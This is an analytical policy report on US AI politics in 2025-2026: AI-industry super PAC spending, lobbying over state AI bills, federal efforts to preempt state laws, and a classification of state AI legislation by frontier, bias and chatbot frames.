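CNBC reported that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to run. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These records don't show that the spending helped them win, because a committee can choose candidates who would have won anyway. Sledge found that by October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

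The industry did badly when it took risks in the general election. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

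Both networks concentrated on Congress, though Leading the Future also backed Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to public radio station WYSU (2026).

### California's legislative races

Technology companies did much better in California's elections for the state legislature, which decides on more AI bills than Congress passes. Two committees did most of the spending:

| Committee | Main donors | Spending |
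|---|---|---|
| Grow California | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, and Tim Draper, a venture capitalist | $24 million |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | $17 million |

Together they accounted for 30% of all independent spending on legislative races in a record year, according to Wolffe (2026), *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*. Both backed moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones. Nearly all their favoured candidates won, and at least nine new members will arrive at the Capitol with business support. In July 2025, Meta also put $20 million into its own committee to support candidates who favour fewer AI rules. Politico put Meta's total contributions to two super PACs at $65 million, according to San Francisco Public Press.

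Outside spending on a race can be lopsided, as it was in Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties. Ada Briceño, a labour leader, had the state Democratic Party's endorsement and led her main Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in her own polling. Between 9 April and the 2 June primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two card rooms spent $500,000 supporting her. She didn't make the November ballot, and Pulido won the seat.

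That is more than Leading the Future spent against Bores, and the race was for a much smaller office. Voters usually know little about legislative candidates, so advertising can be most of what they see about them. But Bores got national news coverage because of the attacks on him. Briceño blames the money for her defeat, and the size of the gap makes that believable.

It is less clear that the money was about AI. Airbnb has other disputes with legislators, and Larsen's fortune comes from cryptocurrency. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (October 2026) reports that Google, Meta and other technology interests gave at least 20% of contributions to outside groups in these races, and that companies wanted to push back against a growing volume of state regulation. The new members have not yet voted on an AI bill.

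### What the money can explain

Lobbying could affect AI bills in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

Lobbying explains little of the rise in the number of bills. A few organisations, such as Workday and the Secure AI Project, have started bills, but company lobbying mostly followed legislation. Public Citizen found that federal lobbying on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022 and jumped in 2023. An OpenSecrets analysis published by Truthout also dates the increase to 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI first lobbied in California in 2024, the year of SB 1047. Anthropic first registered in New York in July 2025, a month after the legislature passed the RAISE Act. ADT's lobbying entry on Colorado's 2024 law starts nine days after the bill was introduced, and the entry for AARP, a group for older Americans, starts about three weeks after. Ortiz and Johnson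 (2026), in *The data center backlash is here*, describe the same order of events in California, where legislators proposed bills on data centres after a public outcry and companies then lobbied to weaken them.

The evidence is stronger for amendments, and the best example is from New York. After the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it and could negotiate changes in private. The resulting amendment ran to 455 lines, more than twice the length of the original act. It brought the act close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

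Senator Gounardes, who sponsored the bill, says that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capital firms during the talks and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. San Francisco Public Press attributes the rewrite to industry lobbying. That is plausible, but a cautious governor might have chosen California's text without that pressure, because Newsom had already signed it and companies could follow one set of rules in both states. Campaign money doesn't show whether lobbying caused the rewrite, because Hochul raised funds with help from Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and also from Bores, who co-hosted an October fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her.

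In California, late amendments to SB 53 cut its fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections and removed its audit requirement after lobbyists complained about earlier drafts. It remains unknown which company asked for which change, because Wiener's office didn't respond to a public-records request and state law exempts legislators' correspondence.

Colorado is a counterexample. In August 2025, a large number of lobbyists won only a delay to the state's AI law, and the narrower replacement came nine months later.

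The hardest question is whether lobbying kills bills, as critics most often allege, because most bills fail anyway and lobbyists don't choose their targets at random. Suppose legislators introduce 100 AI bills. Lobbyists ignore 80 that are unlikely to pass, and five of those become law. They fight the other 20, and 10 become law, but 15 would have without opposition. Lobbying killed five bills, but a simple comparison would suggest that opposition helps a bill, because half of the opposed bills became law, compared with 6% of the ignored ones.

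A fair test of lobbying's effect would compare bills that had similar chances before anyone lobbied. Colorado's records of lobbying positions would allow an attempt, but nobody seems to have published one. Individual cases point in both directions. Google spent heavily in California in 2024 and Newsom vetoed SB 1047, though he gave his own reasons. The next year Google spent about a third as much, and SB 53 became law after Wiener rewrote it.

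Money might also work by frightening legislators who never appear in any record. Catherine Bracy, TechEquity's founder, told CalMatters that lawmakers "see that war chest" and worry that a company will use it against them. Molly White, who runs the tracker that Stan cites, similarly said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the committees mainly want to send a message to other candidates.

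Nobody can count the AI bills that election spending may have deterred legislators from writing, but the number of bills has not fallen. In September 2026, while tens of millions of dollars were going into legislative races, California enacted its chatbot audits and its law on automated dismissals. Any effect on Californian legislators is more likely to show in 2027, when the members whom Meta and Google helped to elect start voting.

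## Federal attempts to stop state AI laws

The super PAC network Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules that would preempt, or override, state laws. Preemption requires a federal rule that the state law conflicts with, and Congress has passed so little on AI that most state AI laws don't conflict with any. Since 2025, President Trump and Republicans in Congress have tried to stop the states anyway, through bills, lawsuits and threats to federal grants.

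### Two failures in Congress

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending package. The House passed the bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Hayden accepts preemption in principle, but he thinks the broad language that technology lobbyists sought would very likely have ended existing state rules on social media too.

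The proposal came too late to affect most of 2025's bills. By the day of the Senate vote, states had enacted 121 AI laws, according to Babwah Brennen, and most legislatures had adjourned.

Supporters tried again that November. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating preemption language. Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". This time supporters hoped to use the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), members of Congress urged the leaders of both chambers to keep the moratorium out, and the attempt failed.

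Disagreement among Republicans helps explain both failures. Whittaker notes in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, that many Republicans in Congress were reluctant to override technology rules their own states had adopted. Some governors also defended those rules against the White House. Jung (2026) concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will require a deal between the parties, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

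### The executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He justified it by arguing that differing state laws make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that states increasingly make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. His example of bias was Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect. He said it might force models to "produce false results" to avoid treating groups differently.

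Trump's instructions to federal officials included these:

- The attorney general had to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), it can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal law or is unlawful for some other reason.
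- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) explains that the list must cover, at a minimum, laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- The same department had to cut off listed states from "non-deployment" broadband money, which is what remains of a federal grant after a state has paid for building its networks.
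- Every other agency had to look for grants that it could tie to a state's AI laws, according to JD Supra's *Trump Executive Order targets “Excessive” state AI laws*.

The order also names kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on child safety and on data centres.

ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that state laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. LawAI, a legal research group, expected the task force to rely on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that burden trade between states even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The task force's other main argument, that state laws conflict with existing federal law, is harder to make because there is little federal law on AI.

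### What came of the threats

The Justice Department set up the task force in a memo dated 9 January 2026, according to S&P Global. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March.

On 6 March the agency that runs the broadband programme postponed its guidance on how states could spend $21 billion of non-deployment money and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Utah's legislature was due to close that day and Florida's a week later, so legislators in both states had to vote without knowing which laws would cost their states money. About 160 state legislators from both parties asked for the money to be released, Telecompetitor reports. Later in the year Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* still described the use of the money as an open question.

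The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but Governor Polis had been asking for changes since he signed the law in 2024.

In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed another way to override state laws. It voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that a court finds a conflict even though Congress never wrote an explicit override. The Electronic Privacy Information Center responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination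 from its law seven weeks before the vote. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November.

### The federal bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hayden prefers a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers.

Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* describes the difference between Blackburn's draft and the White House recommendations as a choice between a federal floor, which lets states add stricter rules, and a federal ceiling, which doesn't. The same choice has divided Congress over a national privacy law.

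In early June, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts published a draft Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to disclose risks and report incidents, and restricted state laws for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would override too many state laws. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats in Congress split over whether to compromise or hold out for broader regulation.

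On 23 July six members, three from each party, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains what it would do to state law. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models:

- transparency
- outside audits and verification
- incident reporting

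The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, their rules for companies and people who use AI, and control over their own purchases. The chatbot laws for children and Colorado's new rules for employers and lenders would therefore mostly survive. Connecticut's protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers would probably survive too, since whistleblowing is not on the list.

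The federal bill also borrows from the state laws it would override. Much of its vocabulary comes from California's earlier law. Its definition of catastrophic risk, for example, has nearly the same thresholds for deaths and damage and lists nearly the same three kinds of harmful model behavior.

### After the midterm elections

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

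Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. In November she proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would give way. It can be hard to say which law is more protective. Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Spending on AI development over three years | $700 million | $3 billion |
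| Yearly audit under Illinois law (revenue above $500 million) | Yes | No |
| Yearly audit under the July FRONTIER Act (revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion) | No | Yes |

Illinois is stricter for Company A, and the federal bill is stricter for Company B. Congress would have to say who makes the comparison, such as a court or an agency, and whether it covers whole laws or single duties.

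Trump can veto any AI bill Congress passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. An analyst told Reuters that Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Republicans tried to pass their moratorium on state AI laws the same way.

### Did states pass fewer laws?

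The executive order came a month before most 2026 sessions opened, so any effect on lawmaking should appear in that year's figures. Babwah Brennen compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025:

| To 1 July | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 109 |
| States with at least one AI law | 39 | 29 |
| AI laws per state that passed any | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Data-centre laws, counted separately | 27 | 28 |

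The number of laws fell by a tenth, and the number of states passing them fell by a quarter. Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws without much reducing the number of laws.

Much of both declines is due to legislative calendars. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota all passed AI laws in 2025 but held no regular session in 2026. Their absence contributed to the drop in the number of states passing AI laws, from 35 to 29. According to AEI, Texas alone passed at least 11 AI laws on the five most common topics in 2025, nearly as many as the total decline of 12. The states that met in both years therefore probably passed about as many AI laws in 2026 as in 2025, or more.

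Some of the remaining decline was probably temporary, because ten of the 21 states without a law were still in session on 1 July. One of the ten, California, passed several in September. But even if all ten enacted a law, the 2026 total would be 39 states, barring special sessions and late signatures. The 2025 total was 46, or 42 without the four states that did not meet in 2026, so at least three of those 42 would have enacted no law in 2026.

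Besides federal pressure, a possible reason is that few states still needed a law on sexual deepfakes after 13 passed their first in the first half of 2025. A state whose only AI law in 2025 dealt with deepfakes could easily have passed no AI laws in 2026.

### Deterred, provoked or redirected

If Trump's order deterred legislators, the decline should be largest in the states most exposed to his threats, those with a lot of broadband money or with Republican leaders who wanted his goodwill. Party control made little difference to whether a state had passed an AI law by July.

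Differences in broadband grants seem to explain little about which states passed AI laws. States that had passed one by July had an average grant of $742 million, compared with $921 million for the others. Counting California among the states with laws changes the averages to about $780 million and $874 million. (Babwah Brennen's article reverses these last two figures, but only this order fits his earlier averages.) Leaving out the four states that held no session, including Texas with its very large grant, would remove most of the remaining gap. The comparison is also rough, because Trump threatened only the leftover part of each grant.

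Deterrence is easier to see in individual bills. White House officials opposed Utah's frontier AI bill, which died, and the sponsor of a Tennessee bill narrowed it after a phone call with them. A comparison of broadband grants would not show this direct pressure on Republican legislators.

Trump's order could also have provoked legislators into acting before Congress could bar them. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing what he had warned them not to do. If legislators were rushing, the number of bills and laws should have risen, especially on the subjects he wanted to stop. The number of bills rose by up to a quarter in NCSL's counts, although bills carried over from 2025 may account for much of the increase. The number of laws did not rise. On the subjects Trump attacked most, Illinois passed a law on frontier AI,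 while Colorado weakened its law on discrimination.

Passing laws quickly would also have given states little legal protection, because the moratorium and the FRONTIER Act both threatened laws already in force. It could still make political sense, since an early state law can shape the federal one, as California's did.

The figures best fit the explanation that the order redirected legislators, which would keep the total about level while shifting laws from the subjects Trump attacked to the ones he exempted. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared in 2026, while chatbot laws multiplied. The Secure AI Project relied on the child-safety exemption to defend Tennessee's narrowed bill, so at least some people working on these bills were using Trump's list as a guide.

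But some of this shift would probably have happened without the order. MultiState had predicted a year of chatbot bills before the legislative sessions opened, and parents were already suing over their children's deaths. Trump may have exempted child safety because Republican legislators already wanted to act on it. Data centres were the other main exempt subject, and the number of laws on them rose only from 27 to 28, although the content of those laws changed. Comparing bills filed before 11 December 2025 with the versions that later passed would show more clearly how much effect the order had.

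## Which risks the bills address

In 2026, state lawmaking on AI shifted its focus from discrimination to chatbots, though the size of the shift depends on what one counts. Deepfakes are a common subject of both bills and laws. Frontier AI is a rare subject of either, although bills on it are the most fiercely contested.

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan name three concerns behind the 2026 bills: children's mental health, automated decisions with serious effects, and worst-case catastrophes. Each of these matches a frame, meaning a way of defining the problem that a bill should solve:

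- *Frontier.* The danger is a highly capable model that helps someone kill many people or that escapes human control. Duties fall on the few companies that train such models.
- *Bias.* The danger is software that treats groups of people unequally when an employer, lender, landlord or insurer makes a decision. Duties fall mostly on the organisations that use the software.
- *Consumer and child protection.* The danger is a product that deceives, exploits or injures the person using it. Duties fall on the company that offers the product.

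### What legislators introduce

Pham and colleagues, who compared 1,804 bills with three templates, also sorted those bills by subject using topic modelling. This statistical method finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and treats each group as a topic. It then estimates how strongly each document belongs to each topic, so one bill might score 60% on health and 30% on education.

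The software found 12 topics, which the researchers merged by hand into seven clusters. A bill had to score at least 25% on a topic to count towards it, and 45 bills scored lower than that on every topic.

| Cluster | State bills, 2023 to mid-April 2025 | Share in 2023 | Share in 2024 | Share in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 497 | 18% | 33% | 22% |
| Task forces | 409 | 27% | 26% | 22% |
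| Consumer protection and system regulation | 288 | 16% | 11% | 17% |
| Education | 277 | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| Health | 170 | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Law enforcement | 133 | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| Social media safety | 96 | 4% | 4% | 6% |

The yearly shares also include bills in Congress. The state counts add up to 1,870, more than the 1,564 state bills, because one bill can belong to several clusters.

The two largest clusters of bills place few requirements on AI companies. Bills on synthetic content mostly concern deepfakes and often punish the person who makes or spreads them, while task-force bills postpone a decision. Bills about bias fall under the consumer protection cluster, which covers audits, impact assessments and notices for high-risk uses of AI.

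Frontier models and chatbots have no clusters of their own because too few bills in early 2025 shared the vocabulary the software needs to detect a topic. Vermont's H 341, on oversight of "inherently dangerous" AI systems, ended up in the consumer protection cluster. The sorting is also rough. The examples of health bills include a Virginia proposal to keep a doctor on duty in every emergency department. The clusters are good enough to show that deepfakes and task forces lead by a wide margin, but not to rank the smaller subjects.

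Gluck and colleagues sorted 210 bills from 2025 that matter to companies into about 18 categories and published each category's share. The smallest share is 0.4%, less than one bill in 210, so they must have given some bills more than one label. The shares fit a total of about 239 labels, with roughly 28 for high-risk decisions of every kind, 23 for employment, 9 for chatbots and 7 for frontier models. A separate "AI safety" category has about 13 more, so a generous count of frontier bills might reach 20.

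In 2025, bias was by far the most common focus of bills that would have bound companies. A year later, chatbots had overtaken it. By July 2026, legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, according to Babwah Brennen. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) gives a similar figure, nearly 100, for chatbots in general.

Many other bills treat AI mainly as an opportunity. *Regulating AI*, the study of reports by 18 state AI committees, found that the committees stressed benefits more than risks across most sectors of the economy. They discussed risks briefly and said little about how one harm might lead to another. These committees often do a legislature's early thinking about AI, which may be one reason so many bills fund training or promote AI in schools.

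The parties' bills also differ in focus. According to Gluck and colleagues, 43% of Republican bills concerned government use of AI or government investment in it, compared with 27% of Democratic bills. Bills on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and health care, made up 34% of the Democratic total and 21% of the Republican total.

### What becomes law

Deepfakes are also a common subject of enacted laws, accounting for 82 of the 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025 that Hayden examined, second only to rules on the government's own use of AI. Consumer protections in a broad sense account for 69, including 26 laws on high-risk decisions and discrimination, 19 on transparency and 10 on chatbots. Some laws may be counted in more than one category.

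The 26 laws on high-risk decisions make the bias frame look stronger than it was. They include rules for health insurers, rules for the state's own software, and a law on using AI to translate government services. Only three apply to decisions across the economy. One is Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect. The other two, from Connecticut and Minnesota, let people opt out of automated profiling that affects important decisions about them.

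According to MultiState, about a dozen bills in 2025 would have imposed broad duties on companies that use AI, and none of those addressing discrimination became law. Virginia came closest, but its Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed the bill. Gluck and colleagues found that only 5 of the year's high-risk AI bills advanced beyond one chamber, while 19 never moved past introduction.

Legislatures passed 15% of the bills on particular uses of AI, the group that includes the bias bills, compared with 24% of those on particular technologies, such as chatbots and frontier models, and 26% of those on liability. These rates slightly overstate the share that became law, because they include bills still awaiting a governor's decision. California's governor later vetoed three of them, on automated management of workers, children's chatbots and digital replicas.

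Denford and colleagues found in their Brookings data that 39% of governance bills passed in 2025, and that bills to protect individuals had the lowest passage rate of any category. The high governance rate is believable, because few people oppose rules about how agencies manage their own software. Only 6 of the 114 governance bills had failed outright.

The low figure for protecting individuals is much less reliable. The theme seems to include bills on sexual deepfakes, but the June 2025 version of the Brookings database recorded no laws on them. Sexual deepfakes are probably the most successful subject in state AI law, so a complete database might well have reversed the ranking.

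By 1 July 2026 states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products, according to Babwah Brennen. Republican states such as Iowa and Democratic states such as Washington passed at least six other laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. States including Connecticut and Nebraska limited software that adjusts prices. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

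Illinois enacted the year's only new frontier law a few days later. In October, California, New York and Illinois were still the only states with such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California added its chatbot audits in September, and Jones reports that it also enacted bills on digital replicas. New York University's Center on Technology Policy publishes its full count each December, so the final 2026 totals by topic are not yet available.

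Despite the collapse, some of the year's new laws impose active duties to prevent discrimination, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that tracks enacted AI laws. Such duties can survive in laws about a single industry. Maryland's 2025 law on health insurers, for example, requires insurers to apply their software fairly and without unlawful discrimination, and subjects the software to performance reviews.

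### The three frames compared

The table counts only bills on frontier models, high-risk decisions across the economy, and chatbots, which are the narrowest reasonable measures of the three frames. The figures for bills introduced in 2025 are the estimates from the labels above.

| | Frontier | Bias | Consumer and child protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills in 2025 | about 7 | about 28 | about 9 on chatbots |
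| Laws in 2025 | 2 | no broad law | chatbot laws in 5 states |
| Bills in 2026 | a handful of states | no count available | over 100 on companion chatbots |
| Laws in 2026 | 1 | no broad law, and Colorado weakened its own | at least 15 on companion chatbots |
| Who sponsors them | Both parties, but all three laws come from Democratic states | Mostly Democrats | Democrats and Republicans about equally |

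The partisan gap on bias is wide. Gluck and colleagues list seven high-risk bills that were enacted or passed at least one chamber in 2025, and Democrats sponsored six of them. The seventh, by a Republican in Utah, narrowed an existing disclosure rule. Another Republican, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, introduced a demanding high-risk bill but replaced it with a much weaker one.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of press coverage or lobbying goes to each frame, so we can only compare attention by looking at individual fights. The largest sums went to fights over the frontier frame. Two networks of super PACs spent about $23 million on the congressional primary of Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier act. White House officials intervened against frontier bills in Utah and Tennessee, and members of Congress drafted a federal bill largely to replace three states' frontier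 laws.

Bias bills have also drawn heavy opposition. More than 150 lobbyists worked on Colorado's bias law during one special session, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Trade groups have opposed chatbot bills too, but no known fight over a chatbot bill has been as large.

Despite the attention they get, frontier laws are among the rarest kinds of AI law. Hayden counted 276 AI laws through 2025, and Babwah Brennen counted 109 in the first half of 2026. Adding the Illinois act makes 386, of which three are frontier laws. The two counts follow different rules, but no plausible adjustment would raise the share much above 1%.

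Frontier bills are rare, but two of roughly seven became law in 2025, a much higher rate than the 12% for AI bills in general. The number of frontier laws also understates their reach. A state's hiring law protects people who apply for jobs there, but when California requires a developer to publish its safety framework, people everywhere can read it. Since only a few companies train frontier models, laws in three states can cover most of those companies.

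Chatbot bills, by contrast, pass at close to the average rate. More than 100 bills have produced 14 laws, a success rate of under 14%. There are many chatbot laws because so many legislators in both parties file bills on the subject. The success rate may rise once late-session states are included.

### Three bills that are hard to sort

Counting bills by frame requires someone to decide which frame each bill belongs to, and a bill's title is often a poor guide. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists selected bills in five states, includes two examples from New York.

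The New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act (A 768) is a bias bill, judged by its duties, though Steptoe lists it under civil liberties and consumer protections. It covers AI systems that make high-risk decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, education and health care. Developers and the companies that use these systems would have had to assess them regularly and manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination. These duties would have applied even where the people affected aren't customers, as with job applicants. Colorado's 2024 law also addressed bias under a consumer title, "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence".

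New York's Protecting Consumers and Jobs From Discriminatory Pricing Act (A 9396B) presents the reverse problem, because a search for "discriminatory" would group it with bills on bias. It would have banned electronic shelf labels and personalised algorithmic prices in food and drug stores. "Discriminatory" here seems to mean charging customers different prices for the same thing, whatever group they belong to. It is a consumer bill with a labour element, because employees would otherwise update the shelf labels.

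A committee replaced the frontier-AI and child-safety plans in Nebraska's LB 1083 with chatbot rules, but the bill kept its number. A tracker would have classified it as a frontier-AI bill in January and a child-protection bill in April.

| Bill | Frame suggested by a keyword search | Frame by its duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York A 768 | Consumer protection | Bias |
| New York A 9396B | Bias | Consumer protection |
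| Nebraska LB 1083 | Depends on the version searched | Frontier and child protection, then child protection only |

The best rule is to code each bill by what it would make people do, allow more than one frame per bill, and record which version the coder read. Most published counts don't meet that standard. Hayden, for example, discusses the frontier AI laws of California and New York under transparency, part of his consumer protection category, so a reader who relied on his headings would find no frontier laws.

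Steptoe's list of enacted measures includes both New York's frontier act and the later bill that amended it, so counting the entries would give New York two frontier laws instead of one.

### Data centres

Data-centre bills fit none of the three frames, because the harm comes from the buildings that run AI rather than the software. These bills deal with electricity prices, water and land, and can do so without mentioning AI.

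For about 15 years, state laws on data centres did little except grant them tax breaks, according to Babwah Brennen. In 2025 a few states set up separate electricity rates for very large customers or changed their permit rules. The number of laws by mid-year barely changed in 2026, but many of the 28 new ones impose restrictions:

- Oklahoma requires electric companies to create rates that make very large customers pay the costs they cause. These include costs left over if a customer closes or shrinks its operations.
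- Alabama has its Public Service Commission review contracts for very large electricity users.
- Idaho limits the sources from which data centres can buy cooling water.
- Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment, and Maine excluded data centres from a tax exemption for business equipment.

Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium on new data centres, which the governor vetoed. New York's legislature passed one too, and it was awaiting the governor's decision in July.

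Oklahoma, Alabama and Idaho are Republican states, and Washington and Maine are Democratic ones. Before 2026, states had competed for data centers, so this is a change of direction. Legislators are also dealing with a cost their voters can see, more plainly than in other parts of AI policy, because it may appear on electricity bills.

### Why the bias frame lost ground

President Trump's executive order came in December 2025, after the decline had begun. By then, Virginia's governor had vetoed the strongest bill of the year, Connecticut's bill had failed twice, and Colorado had postponed its law. Two Democratic governors, Ned Lamont in Connecticut and Jared Polis in Colorado, caused many of these setbacks. The order added pressure to an approach that was already failing in states Trump didn't control.

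Chatbot bills had an advantage because people could easily picture the victims. Hayden's memo names two teenagers who died after talking to chatbots, but no one in its passage on discrimination. Some people do bring bias complaints, such as Derek Mobley, a job applicant who is suing Workday, but most applicants in his position never learn that software ranked them. Frontier bills address a catastrophe that hasn't happened, which may be why their supporters in Republican states added protections for children.

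Opponents could call bias bills unnecessary because discrimination is already illegal, but existing law helped chatbot bills. The attorneys general of Utah and Florida had already sued Snapchat over its My AI chatbot, accusing the company of treating minors deceptively. A chatbot bill can build on the power to bring such suits and on the age checks and parental controls that legislators had been writing for social media. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) attributes the move towards narrower bills to the growing overlap between AI policy and children's online safety. Laws on insurers can similarly rely on insurance departments, and laws on data centres can rely on utility commissions.

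Bills tied to existing law can still fail. Illinois's HB 3021 and Massachusetts's S 243, which both failed, would have used ordinary consumer law to make businesses tell customers when they were talking to a machine. All 29 civil liberties and consumer measures that Steptoe lists from Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia had failed by August 2026, although the list is selective and New York passes few bills on any subject.

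The breadth of bias bills increased opposition to them, since a rule on every important decision affects employers, banks, landlords, insurers and hospitals at once. But breadth can't be the only reason they failed. New York legislators also introduced separate bills requiring bias tests or impact assessments from landlords, banks and real estate platforms, and those failed too.

The word "bias" was also partisan, as the fights in Idaho and Colorado before ChatGPT had shown. Hayden notes that the Trump administration has called laws like Colorado's "woke". The administration also called New York's frontier act "woke", although that act is about catastrophic harm.

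Later laws kept much of the structure of the bias bills but dropped the word "bias". Gluck and colleagues found that Colorado's idea of regulating "high-risk" systems or "consequential decisions" influenced 2025 laws in Utah and Montana. Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas used a similar structure in laws on the government's own use of AI. All five states have Republican-controlled legislatures, and their laws left out Colorado's general duty on companies to prevent discrimination. Connecticut's 2026 law likewise requires employers to disclose their use of AI but does not mention algorithmic discrimination.

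Cost to the state probably mattered less, though the evidence is thin. A disclosure rule costs a state almost nothing until someone breaks it, and disclosure became the most common safeguard in the 2025 laws on specific uses of AI. Enforcing a duty to prevent discrimination requires officials who can read and evaluate an impact assessment. Legislators rarely proposed creating an agency to do this, and only about two of the labels in the 2025 count are for new regulatory agencies.

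Data-centre laws are the easiest on state budgets. Washington gains revenue by ending a tax exemption, and Oklahoma's rates make the data centres pay the cost. But cost can't explain why frontier laws advanced while bias laws retreated, because both need experts to enforce them. Frontier bills covered fewer companies than bias bills, and by 2026 some of the largest of them supported the bills.
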